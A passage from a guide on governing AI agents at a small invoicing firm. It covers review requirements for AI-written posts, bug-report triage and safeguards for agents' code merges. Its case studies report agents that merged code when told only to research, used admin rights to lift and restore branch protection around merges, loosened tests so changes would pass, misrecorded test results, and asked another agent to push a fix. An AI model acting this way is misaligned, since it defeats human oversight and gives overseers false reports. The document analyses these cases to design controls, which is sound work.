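The exemption applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, a written policy that nobody applied to the text, and quick approval without real engagement don't qualify. A marketing colleague can approve the post about exports, but the firm's accountant should review the one about invoicing law. It also isn't enough for a second AI system to review the text and a person to then check the grammar, and the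 guidelines give almost exactly that example.

Under the guidelines, the exemption is also void if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after a person has signed it off. An agent that shortens an approved post to fit a newsletter can therefore bring back the duty to disclose, unless somebody reviews the shorter version. This matches the verdicts on scheduling and alternative versions, though for a different reason.

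Editorial responsibility means that a person or company has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Under the guidelines, the name and contact details of that person, company or post-holder should be easy to find, for example in the website's legal information. The invoicing firm can name itself. It should also record who reviewed each post on a matter of public interest, which version they read and which sources they opened, because an approval without that record would prove little to a regulator.

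Firms can also sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* and rely on its measures to show that they comply. The code had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Its measures for firms that publish AI-written text include internal documentation, staff training and a way to deal with missing labels (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). A firm that publishes one or two such posts a month could reasonably keep its own records instead, but it would have to convince the authorities that those records are adequate.

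The exemption depends on whether a person reviewed the post, even if the post contains mistakes. If European law had applied to the *Sacramento Bee*'s article, the reporters' review might well have satisfied it despite the mistake. The Act also lets a firm skip the review and label the post with a notice that readers can see when they first open it. Labeling would be cheaper, but it would do little to reduce the firm's losses. At Meta, the label did not stop a colleague from following bad advice, and a customer who reads the wrong price above an AI label will still expect to pay that price.

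## Bug reports: which triage steps need approval

The customer who sent a bug report gets an email whenever somebody comments on it or closes it, so triage can reach the customer several times. A blog post reaches the public only when somebody publishes it. The firm's agent also makes changes to bug reports that matter mostly to staff. The table shows whether each action needs approval during the pilot.

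| Action | Verdict | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a label | No approval, sampled check | Labels that start another automated job |
| Setting the type (bug, question, feature request) | No approval, sampled check | Doubtful cases stay marked as bugs |
| Setting the priority | No approval, but a person skims the low ones daily | A fixed rule covers customers who can't send invoices |
| Suggesting a duplicate to staff | No approval | Closing a report as a duplicate counts as closing |
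| Assigning the report | No approval | Assigning it to a coding agent |
| Commenting publicly | Approve | Fixed messages that a person wrote |
| Closing | Approve | None at the start of the pilot |
| Locking the discussion | Not a job for the agent | None |
| Handling a possible security report | A person does it | The agent may raise the alarm |

### Changes that mostly affect staff

*TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on four triage tasks. It used 75 closed reports from EDK II, an open-source project for firmware (the code that starts a computer before its operating system loads).

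| Task | Best result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a developer | 97% right | 37 reports |
| Setting a low, medium or high priority | 67% right | 75 reports |
| Finding duplicates | 1 of 2 pairs | 75 reports |
| Finding invalid reports | 1 of 4 | 75 reports |

These samples are tiny. The 97% is 36 correct out of 37, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The researchers also used the same reports to pick the best of ten models and to score it, which inflates the result. The next best model chose the right developer only 88% of the time. However, the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

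The counts of duplicates and invalid reports probably also make the models look better than they are. The researchers confirmed most of them by reading reports that a model had flagged, so a duplicate that every model missed would not be counted. Accuracy can also be misleading when duplicates are rare. A model that never flagged anything still scored about 97% on duplicates, so the firm should ask how many duplicates its agent found.

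Labels need no approval, because the mistakes a review would prevent aren't worth the reviewer's time. Without an agent, a report usually gets no label at all. *LabelMate* (2026) cites a count of more than 10 million reports on GitHub in which only 46% had one. A fixed list keeps an agent from making a mess of the labeling scheme, and it needs no reviewer because the executor can refuse any label that isn't on it. When researchers instead let a small language model invent labels for 13,210 reports, it produced 8,020 different ones and used more than 60% of them only once.

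A wrong type can do more harm than a wrong label. If the agent files a bug as a feature request, the report may land on a planning list where nobody treats it as a fault. Models seem to be poor at telling the two apart. In *TianoForge*, only one of the ten models found any of the invalid reports, which included reports of behaviour working as designed. The models had been instructed to treat doubtful reports as valid. The firm should copy that instruction, because marking a bug as a question could lose it a customer, while leaving a question marked as a bug wastes only a few minutes of a developer's time.

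Priorities are the hardest triage step to decide on. By the earlier arithmetic, if each mistake costs 2 dollars, reviewing a label is worthwhile once the agent gets more than 31% of them wrong. The best model in *TianoForge* got 33% of priorities wrong, and the error rate was 44% when the researchers ran all four tasks in sequence on the 37 reports. Those rates would justify a review, but many of the mistakes are probably between neighbouring levels and cost almost nothing. Reviewing all 150 priorities would also take 75 minutes a week, and the firm has about half an hour to spare.

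It makes more sense to check only for the harmful mistakes, which are serious bugs marked as low priority. If the agent marks about 37% of reports as low priority, the share in the EDK II sample, that is around 11 each working day. A developer can skim their titles in two minutes and raise the priority of any that look serious. The firm should also add the question "Does this stop you from sending invoices?" to its report form and have a script give the highest priority to any report with a yes, whatever the agent proposes.

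A few dozen recent reports with carefully chosen priorities are probably a better guide for the agent than the firm's whole archive. When Siavash and colleagues added examples from the project's previous tracker, nine of the ten models got worse at assigning priorities. The old tracker had apparently followed different conventions.

The agent can also assign bug reports without approval. The argument for requiring approval is that it could prevent "bug tossing", which *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers, describes as a report passing from one developer to the next until somebody can fix it. That matters at Mozilla, which receives around 300 reports a day and has a great many developers. In a firm with a handful of developers, someone who gets the wrong report passes it on the same day. The 97% in *TianoForge* also depended on rules in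 the prompt about which developer handles which part of the code, so the firm should write such rules down first.

Assigning a report to a coding agent is different because it starts work on a code change. Each change takes 30 minutes to review, and the firm has capped its agents at 36 changes a week, so a person should choose which reports to assign.

The agent can suggest that a bug report is a duplicate without approval if only staff see the suggestion. A wrong suggestion wastes a minute, and a missed duplicate may lead two developers to investigate the same fault. The risk is higher when software acts on the suggestion, for example by posting it to the customer or closing the report. The firm should then apply the verdict for commenting or closing.

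Speed is the best argument against requiring approval for any of these changes. The 37 reports in *TianoForge* had waited an average of 10.9 days for somebody to take them on, and the models processed all of them in about seven minutes. Nearly all of that time was presumably waiting rather than work. If the agent's labels and assignments then have to wait for approval, much of the delay will return.

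### Comments to customers

A person should approve each comment that the agent writes itself, for the same reasons as replies on the blog. But if the agent drafts 30 requests for missing details a week (an invented figure), approving them at a minute each would use up the firm's spare half hour, and customers would wait longer to learn that the firm needs a screenshot.

Most of these requests could use the same few sentences, so a person can approve them once. Anthropic does this in the public bug tracker for Claude Code. When a report gets the label "needs-info", a script posts a fixed message that asks for the version, the operating system and any error messages. Another label triggers a request for steps to reproduce the fault. The agent chooses the label but doesn't write the text, so the worst mistake it can make is sending a customer the wrong standard question, which is annoying but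 commits the firm to nothing.

### How Next.js closed 1,462 reports

The best evidence is on closing reports. The Next.js team first tried closing old reports without reading them. In January 2025, when the backlog peaked at 3,109, the team added a program that flagged any report nobody had touched for two years (later 18 months) and closed it after a further wait. These closures helped reduce the backlog to 2,244 by August 2026. But the program couldn't distinguish reports that were inactive because somebody had fixed the bug from those nobody had ever looked at, and Hernanz admits that it closed some reports the team should have kept.

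A developer on the forum of Rails, another framework for building websites, objected to the same practice in *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*. Rails closed reports after three months of inactivity, even if someone else had reproduced the fault. The developer argued that a project with too many reports should let people see that, and that users who can't find a closed report will file it again.

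The team then built an agent to investigate every open report. Each investigation ran in a fresh sandbox and had up to four steps:

1. The agent read the discussion and checked which versions of Next.js the team still supported.
2. It searched related reports, code changes, releases and documentation.
3. If necessary, it tried to reproduce the fault on the version in the report, on the latest stable release and on the newest test version.
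4. It looked for evidence against its own first conclusion.

The agent returned a confidence score, a main reason for closing, a summary and links to its evidence. In Hernanz's example, a report scored 86 because the team had merged a fix and the crash no longer occurred on supported releases. Failing to reproduce a fault was not enough for a high score, since the agent might not have recreated the user's set-up correctly.

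The agent could read but not change anything outside its sandbox. This protects the project better than the team's other precaution, which was telling the agent to ignore any instructions in the text of a bug report.

The team ran up to 200 investigations at once. At 30 minutes each, the whole backlog needed about 1,100 hours of agent time, which 200 parallel sessions could finish in under six hours. The maintainers took several weeks to review the results, although most reviews only required reading a summary and checking the sources. A firm planning a similar clean-up should therefore base its schedule on its reviewers' hours.

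By September 4, the project had closed 1,462 reports and had 995 left, although 218 new ones had arrived in the meantime. The reasons for closing were:

| Reason | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

If a problem is said to be fixed already, a reviewer can open the fix and check. It is harder to check whether something is expected behaviour, because that is partly a matter of opinion and the user who reported it evidently expected something else. The firm's reviewer should spend more of the available time on reports where that is the reason given.

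### How far to trust the 99.8%

Three of the 1,462 reports were open again on September 4, so 99.8% had stayed closed. That percentage does not measure the agent's accuracy.

Maintainers had read the evidence behind every result in the queue, and any mistakes they caught never became closures, so the 99.8% describes the agent and the maintainers together. Anyone who wants to remove the maintainers' review needs to know how often they disagreed with the agent, particularly when it gave a high score, but the post doesn't include that figure. The total also includes some reports that maintainers closed outside this review.

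The software automatically reopened a closed report if the user who had opened it, or anyone who had commented before it was closed, replied with a reason within 14 days. Other users with the same fault had to either persuade a maintainer to reopen it or file a new report.

The biggest gap in counting reopenings is that many people don't object when their report is wrongly closed. Some of these reports were years old, and the people who filed them may have switched to another tool or forgotten about them. If one in ten people with a wrongly closed report asked for it back, three reopenings would mean 30 wrong closures, or 2%. If only one in fifty did, there would be 150, or 10%. Nobody knows the real proportion. As a rough comparison, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 4.1% of people whose code changes maintainers had flagged as low-quality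 AI output protested against the flag or the closure. Many of those closures were probably deserved, so 4.1% is not the rate at which people protest against mistakes, but it suggests that most people don't protest.

A direct test would be to draw 100 closed reports at random and have someone investigate them again without seeing the agent's conclusions, which would take a day or two. The firm should do this during its pilot, because a customer who gives up on a bug report may also give up on the product. It has far fewer closures, so its sample should be smaller.

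### Closing without a person

Next.js now closes up to 25 bug reports a week without human involvement if a research agent and a checking agent agree. Every Monday, the research agent examines up to 100 open reports that have had no activity for at least 30 days. If anyone adds to a report after the research, the team discards the result.

This is a reasonable step for Next.js. The maintainers read the evidence on well over a thousand reports first, and the cap limits the damage. Even if one automatic closure in ten were wrong, that would be two or three reports a week, and users can have them reopened. It is less clear how much protection the checking agent adds, because if both agents run on similar models, they may misread the evidence in the same way. The checking agent also writes its comment freely, so users get text that no person has read.

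The invoicing firm has more to lose and no track record yet. Its customers are small-business owners, and many of them will read "closed" as a refusal. A person there should review each of the 40 weekly closures before it happens, which takes two hours a week. This delays closures, but hardly anyone is in a hurry to have a report closed, so the reading time is almost the only drawback. *I let the AI close duplicate issues. Then I turned that off* describes a developer who let his own triage tool close duplicates, then gave that decision back to people. It is a single anecdote about a small tool, but duplicates look like the easiest closures to automate, and even they caused trouble.

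The firm can later stop reviewing some closures only if its reviewers have seen enough correct ones by the end of the pilot.

### Two thousand reports a week

People can no longer review every closure on Anthropic's public tracker for Claude Code. In *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, azkore (2026) counted about 2,000 new reports a week in March 2026 and estimated that bots had made between 49% and 71% of all closures. azkore, a user of the product, discloses that its own model, Claude, researched and wrote the analysis.

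The complaint is about how three bots work together. According to azkore, the first posts a list of possible duplicates under a new report. Three days later, the second closes the report unless its author has clicked thumbs-down on the first bot's comment. A week after the closure, the third locks the discussion. If the bug is still there, the user has to file a new report, which the first bot may match with the locked one. Support for fixing a bug ends up spread across many closed reports.

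In the example, a bug made users' names for their saved conversations disappear. At least 12 reports described it or closely related bugs. Users traced the cause in the program and suggested several fixes, but no staff member visibly replied on those 12 reports. An Anthropic engineer did reply on a related report, and azkore acknowledges that the company may track bugs internally.

The scripts in the repository confirm much of this account. Anthropic marks reports as stale after 14 days without activity and closes them after another 14. It closes reports labelled invalid after three days, and those that need more information after seven. The closing message asks users to open a new report if the problem is still relevant. The scripts leave open any report with at least ten thumbs-up or with a comment from a person since the warning.

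Anthropic added some of these protections after problems arose. An earlier version of the script counted the days since the label was added and ignored replies, so it closed active reports even after users had answered the warning. Before the company added the fixed messages, users saw only a new label and then, days later, a notice that the report was closed. The repository's change history describes both problems and their fixes.

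Reading 2,000 reports a week at three minutes each would take 100 hours, before anybody had investigated any of them. azkore accepts that a tracker of this size needs automation, but objects that the visible effort goes into sorting and closing reports, with little sign that anyone draws staff attention to the serious ones. The criticism is fair, because the labelling bot's published instructions allow it only to add or remove labels, so a report with a precise diagnosis gets the same treatment as a vague one.

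The invoicing firm receives only 150 reports a week, so it can't use volume as an excuse. It can adopt the practice of warning customers before closing a report and cancelling the closure if they reply. Protecting popular reports wouldn't help much, because customers probably can't see or vote for each other's reports.

### GitHub's approvals for bug reports

In July 2026 GitHub released a public preview of three controls for agents that change bug reports. An agent can suggest a change, which waits in a panel on the report until somebody accepts or declines it. It can rate its confidence in each change as high, medium or low, and the tracker then applies the high-confidence changes and holds the others for review. It also records a reason for each change. Administrators can adjust the confidence threshold, and staff can search for all reports with suggestions waiting.

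At launch, the controls covered labels, fields (such as priority), types, assignments and closures, but not comments. The firm most needs to hold comments and closures for approval.

The company calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". If an agent has permission to change reports, whether it suggests a change or applies it directly depends on its instructions. This is an instructed gate, as defined earlier, with a good review interface.

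The confidence rating has a related weakness, because it comes from the agent whose work is under review. A customer's report containing accidentally or deliberately misleading text could produce a wrong closure with a high rating, and the default settings would apply it immediately. GitHub's ratings may still be useful for ordinary mistakes. To find out, the firm can compare the error rates for high, medium and low ratings in its weekly sample of labels. If about a third of the low-confidence labels are wrong, reviewing only those would be worthwhile, although reviewing every label would not.

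The firm should use the panel for labels, types and assignments, where a missed mistake does little harm. It should keep the protected environment for closures, because that withholds the executor's credentials until a named person approves. The recorded reason is the agent's own argument for the change, so reviewers should still open the evidence first.

### Locking a discussion

Locking a bug report stops further comments on it. Projects lock old reports to keep them from filling up with unrelated complaints, and they can do this without a language model. Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, uses a scheduled program called *Lock Threads* to lock closed reports after 14 days without activity.

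The objection to locking closed bug reports is that it removes the easiest way to correct a mistake. Next.js users have 14 days to ask for reopening by commenting, and a seven-day lock like Claude Code's would halve that. A customer whose report is wrongly closed and quickly locked has to file a new one.

The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to lock anything. If old discussions become a nuisance, the firm can lock reports on a fixed schedule, a month or more after they close, and staff can lock abusive discussions by hand. With 150 reports a week, the firm may never need either measure.

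### Reports about security

A person should handle any report that might describe a security fault, from the first reading to the reply. The agent can alert a named colleague in a private message. It shouldn't comment on the report, close it or give it a visible "security" label, because on a public tracker that would point attackers to an unfixed fault.

Agents may also overlook these reports. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026), two small language models found on average 20% and 30% of the security reports in several collections, though both found more than three quarters of those from Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. Current models are much stronger, so these figures don't predict how well the firm's agent will do, but they show that a score from one project may not carry over to another. If 2% of the firm's reports concerned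 security, there would be three a week, and an agent that found 30% would miss two of them.

Customers won't always describe a security problem as one. Someone who writes "I can see another company's invoices in my list" has reported a serious data leak, but an agent may mistake it for a display fault. The firm should use a script to send a person every report that mentions other people's data, passwords or logging in, even if the agent hasn't flagged it. Ten false alarms a week at three minutes each would take half an hour, a small burden compared with the harm from one missed leak.

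Agents can be more useful in investigating these reports, and the reason to use them is that there are so many reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Models sorted the reports, and three reviewers checked the cases where two models disagreed. The share of reports in which people had used AI to find the bug or write the report rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

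An instruction to close bug reports that look AI-written can become outdated and lead an agent to discard genuine vulnerabilities. It would have seemed sensible in January 2026, when curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for security reports because fewer than 5% proved to be real vulnerabilities. By April the share had recovered to around 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

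How a report reads is a poor guide to whether it is true. Liu and colleagues found that reports had about 2.25 times the odds of being valid when reporters had used AI to reproduce the fault, while using AI to write the text made no difference. AI-made reproductions still need checking, because maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of the others. The firm's own agent may make the same kind of mistake. When it proposes to close a report because it couldn't reproduce a customer's fault, the reviewer should check that its test did what the customer described.

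## Code changes: review and merge rights

A wrong label affects one bug report, but a mistake in the invoicing code can affect every customer at once. The firm's agents prepare 30 code changes a week, and the firm has set aside half an hour to review each. That time is wasted if an agent, or a colleague in a hurry, can add code to the product without a review. The firm should therefore set its code-hosting platform to block unreviewed changes before it decides how to review them.

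### Rules for the shared code

The best record of what goes wrong without these rules comes from Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 pull requests that his three-person engineering team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Agents were involved in about 84% of them. Manji ran many of those agents through his own GitHub account and tightened the rules as he went.

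An agent should be able to push code only to its own branches. Otherwise it can overwrite a colleague's unfinished work or add to a change that somebody else has already tested.

The shared branch from which the firm builds its product should be a protected branch, so that GitHub accepts changes to it only when they meet set conditions. The basic conditions are a pull request, an approval and passing tests. For about its first ten weeks, Bashi AI let administrators merge without approval. Only 103 of the 391 merges in that time had both an approval and a passed test for the final version of the code. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

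Branch protection covers only the branches a firm names. On October 14 an agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds into working branches that had no protection. Six of the seven had approvals for earlier versions only, and their tests started eight to 11 minutes after the merges. The combined change still needed a fresh approval and a passed test to enter the shared branch, so no untested code reached the product. A firm with 30 changes a week can avoid the problem by opening every pull request directly against the shared branch.

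The person who approves a change should not be the one who requested it, as with every approval in the pilot. Two researchers found that a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of 25,264 open-source agent pull requests from mid-2025, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

GitHub enforces this rule for its own agent, Copilot. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns its customers that GitHub can't do the same when an agent uses a person's account, because it can't tell the two apart. From October 3, all 263 changes that people or agents merged into Bashi AI's shared branch had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases (27%), the only such approval came from an agent session using Manji's account, which would have looked to an auditor like a review by a second person.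 Some of those approvals passed on a decision Manji had made and others relied on the agent's own assessment, but he kept no record of which.

The firm should require an approval from a team that contains only people. Giving the agent its own account is not enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them. GitHub offers the team approval setting only for repositories that belong to an organisation, so a firm that keeps its code in its founder's personal account has to move it to an organisation first.

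Changes to some parts of the code need approval from particular people, whom the firm lists by folder in a code owners file. The invoicing firm's list should cover login, payments, database changes, and the files that control building and deployment. Without the list, whoever is free approves a change to the payment code. One approval is enough even if an entry names several owners, so naming the whole team would add no protection. Two people per entry, an owner and a deputy, is about right.

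Build and deployment files are easy to overlook because they often change alongside ordinary code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that when agents changed both in one pull request, 43.1% to 56.2% of those requests merged without human inspection. Those that people reviewed waited about 16 to 50 hours. If such a pull request also changes the automated test settings, passing the tests no longer proves much.

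New commits (saved sets of edits) should cancel earlier approvals. Without this setting, the firm could merge 400 lines when the reviewer had approved only 40. At Bashi AI, the setting cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks, on a quarter of the pull requests that the team merged. The repeat reviews took less work than one might expect from that count, because in 29 cases the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with the shared code. One of Manji's engineers described approving unchanged work again as "close to zero effort". The firm should also require somebody other than the last person to push to approve the final version. Otherwise, a reviewer could correct a line and then approve their own correction.

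The agent must not be able to approve its own work or edit any of these rules. Manji's account had administrator rights, so his agents had them too. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helpers and put it back. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds afterwards. During a later security repair, the rules were off around individual merges and a merge script was the only check left. The script recorded four changes as passing their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test running before the merge.

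GitHub shows the current rules but not past ones, so the firm needs its own log of every rule change. Before the pilot, it should also test that a pull request approval from the agent's account does not count and that the account cannot edit the rules.

### Who may start the tests

By default, a person has to click a button before automated jobs run on Copilot's pull requests. If nobody clicks before the review, the reviewer may spend half an hour on code that fails its first test. Administrators can turn this requirement off, but then the jobs run code that nobody has read. If the agent has rewritten the file that defines a job, the new version may run with whatever passwords that job can reach. The code owners file doesn't prevent this, because it takes effect at the merge, after the jobs have run. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds the job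 definition files.

The approval click is a weak safeguard. If agents push to each pull request three times (an invented figure), the firm faces 90 prompts a week, nearly all for harmless code. The firm should give the test jobs only invented data and move the deployment passwords into a protected environment that a rewritten job can't open. It should then turn off the click, which GitHub has allowed since March. Until it has made these changes, it should keep the click and have the person look at the job files before approving.

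### What happens to agents' pull requests

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) closely examines 717 agent pull requests, 353 rejected and 364 merged, from a set of 9,799 that people had commented on in popular open-source projects.

| Outcome | What the record showed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 35.7% |
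| Rejected | Other causes, such as a duplicate or an inactive request | 31.2% |
| Rejected | No visible reason | 33.1% |
| Merged | No visible revision after review | 79.1% |
| Merged | The agent revised its work after feedback | 7.7% |
| Merged | A reviewer edited the code | 7.7% |
| Merged | Unclear | 5.5% |

The number of rejected changes is therefore a poor measure of an agent's quality. Reviewers should choose a reason from a short list whenever they reject a change. Otherwise, at the end of the pilot, the firm will blame the agent for rejected requests that a colleague had already dealt with.

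The 79.1% is as hard to interpret as any approval without a comment. The share also depended heavily on the agent. Reviewers had visibly shaped 29 of 49 merged changes from Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though some of the gap probably comes from the habits of the projects that use each one. In a smaller and newer sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. That is far above the 14% that Agarwal and colleagues found for early 2026, perhaps because Amplifying doesn't count developers as reviewers when they review an agent's work from the account that opened the request.

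Agents' code does no worse than people's on average after it is merged, but results vary widely between products. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects later reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Those changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the ranking is probably out of date, but a firm that switches agents during its pilot should still restart its error count.

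Merged code can also fall short of what the agent claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 changes that agents had offered as speed improvements and maintainers had merged. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program handled inputs that no test covered.

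Milanese (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that those with detectable agent involvement added tests more often than the others and deleted them less often. Reviewers still have to check changes to tests, because a loosened test can let through the error it was meant to catch.

Evidence that agents write more redundant code than people is limited. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each new function resembled the most similar function already in the project, and kept the highest score from each pull request. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, where 1 would be a near-perfect match, so agents more often rewrote something the project already had. But the measurement covers only one Python project. In a wider set of projects, the researchers found that review comments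 on agents' work were more neutral or positive in tone than those on people's work, which they read as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests pointed to existing code outside the change, with no robust difference from comments on people's pull requests. This only slightly weakens the case that agents are unusually likely to overlook existing code, because reviewers can't mention a duplicate they haven't noticed.

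*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which reviewers did not object to AI-written changes as such. They said the effort of review depended on whether a change had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code once it was merged. When any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it. The firm should give that work to whoever asked the agent for the change. Before requesting a review, that person should read the result and write a few lines on what it does and how they tried it. At five minutes per change, this takes two and a half hours a week in total, none of which comes out of the reviewers' 25 hours.

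### Reading one change

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine. Its most useful rules are to check for weakened tests before reading any code, and to demand a new test that fails on the old version. The firm allows 30 minutes, which leaves time to run the program as well:

1. Read the request and write down in one sentence what should change (3 minutes).
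2. Read the tests. Look for any that the agent has deleted, skipped or loosened, and run the new ones on the old code, where they should fail (7 minutes).
3. Read the change. Search the project for existing code that does the same job as each new function, and mark every edit that doesn't serve the sentence from the first step (10 minutes).
4. Run the program on the customer's own example and on one or two that the agent didn't choose (7 minutes).
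5. Approve the change or request corrections (3 minutes).

Reviewers should read the request before the code, because those who start with the code tend to accept the interpretation of the problem it is based on. If the purpose of the change doesn't fit into one sentence, or the change touches more than five unrelated files, the reviewer should stop and ask for smaller changes.

In an invented case, a customer in Leeds creates an invoice at half past midnight on July 1, and the exported file dates it June 30, which puts it in the wrong quarter for tax. The firm's servers run on universal time, an hour behind British summer time. The agent's pull request changes 41 lines in three files, and every test passes. The reviewer writes, "The export should show the customer's local date."

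The tests contain one new line and one edited line:

```
New:     assert row["date"] != ""

Before:  assert total == 36.06
After:   assert abs(total - 36.06) < 0.05
```

The new test checks only that the export contains some date. It also passes on the old code, so it doesn't test the repair. The edited test previously required an exact total and now accepts one that is nearly five pence out, although the request didn't involve totals.

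The agent made the second edit because it had also "simplified" the tax calculation in the export file. The firm rounds tax on each line of an invoice, but the new code rounds it once at the end. For three lines of £10.02 at 20%, the old method gives 3 × £2.00 = £6.00 in tax, and the new one gives £6.01. The exact test failed, so the agent loosened it. A customer's exported total would then differ by a penny from the invoice they had already sent.

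The reviewer also finds a new function that converts universal time to a local date. They search the code and find an existing function that does the same thing for printed invoices. If both remain, a later fix to one would leave the same bug in the other.

Then the reviewer runs the export. The Leeds invoice now correctly shows July 1, but an invoice from an old account with no time zone on record stops the export with an error. The existing function would have avoided the error by using the firm's default time zone. No test covered that account. Manji's two engineers both said their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and that reading the changed lines alone added little.

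The reviewer requests three corrections: use the existing function, undo both the tax edit and the loosened test, and make the new test require the exact date. Approving the change on condition that the agent makes these corrections would be a mistake. One of Manji's engineers approved two pull requests with a written precondition, but the platform recorded them as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the precondition being met.

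### Merging without a person

In the review above, a person caught four problems in half an hour. Some companies now argue that reviews like this are too rare to justify making everyone wait. Monperrus (2026) goes furthest in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that people reading an agent's plausible code on a screen are badly placed to find subtle errors, that they therefore approve whatever looks right, and that the queue grows as agents get faster. He would have independent agents review routine changes and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which somebody must be legally responsible. The paper offers no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from benchmarks of writing code rather than reviewing it.

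Vercel, the company behind Next.js, describes in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, where people had approved over half of the changes without a comment. A language model now labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, security or infrastructure count as high risk. A person must review these, along with any change to 100 or more files or to a path that has a code owner, and an agent approves the rest.

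The team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review, and two of the 513 that somebody chose to review. The gap is small enough to be chance, and since engineers decided which changes to have reviewed, the two groups may have differed from the start. As with the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts count only the faults that somebody has noticed. Still, if unreviewed changes had often broken things visibly, the team would have reverted some of the 671.

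Vercel's preparation is more worth copying than its result. For about the first three weeks, the model only labelled changes, and the team compared its labels with their own judgement. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels before they took effect. The team also set stopping conditions in advance, including a revert rate above three times the usual 1.7%. Once reviewers had fewer changes to read, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

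Other companies report similar gains. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves about 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its agent refuses large changes, which pushes engineers to submit small ones. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Ship, a set of agents that can review, repair and approve changes, so that code can merge with no person involved. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) cites company figures showing that, between June and September, the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled and the proportion it reverted dropped by over 40%. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as saying that Claude's review is one layer of a broader process, so the figures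 don't isolate the approving agent's contribution.

Anthropic also keeps people in its own review process. Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that the review system may ask for no human approval of changes to written instructions, one reviewer for ordinary product changes and two for the riskiest. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that people also review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risk. He describes an agent that investigated incidents and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that had permission and asked it to push a fix, but a human review caught the request.

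The main argument against automatic merging is that even narrow classes of changes let in some that don't belong. Athena Intel, which sends "mechanical" changes down a fast path, traces its first production incident of the agent era to a change wrongly labeled mechanical. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in 12 would pass as low risk unless it touched a path assigned to a code owner.

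Exempting spelling corrections from human approval is the easiest exemption to justify, but it has to be defined by file, not by how small the edit looks. When Intercom tried its reviewing agent on old pull requests, the agent objected to a one-line wording change that everybody had thought harmless, because the new wording contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. Intercom doubts that a person would have found the conflict, so the example also supports using AI reviewers. An exemption for documentation has to exclude the instruction files that agents read, which are also plain text.

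Minor updates to outside software packages can bring in thousands of new lines that neither the reviewer nor the agent has read, though they look just as safe because the visible change may be a single version number. Clinton's team designs against poisoned packages, among other threats. Approving the version number adds little unless the reviewer also reads the release notes. Waiting a few days before updating probably protects the firm more, because other users may find a malicious release first.

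### What AI reviewers miss

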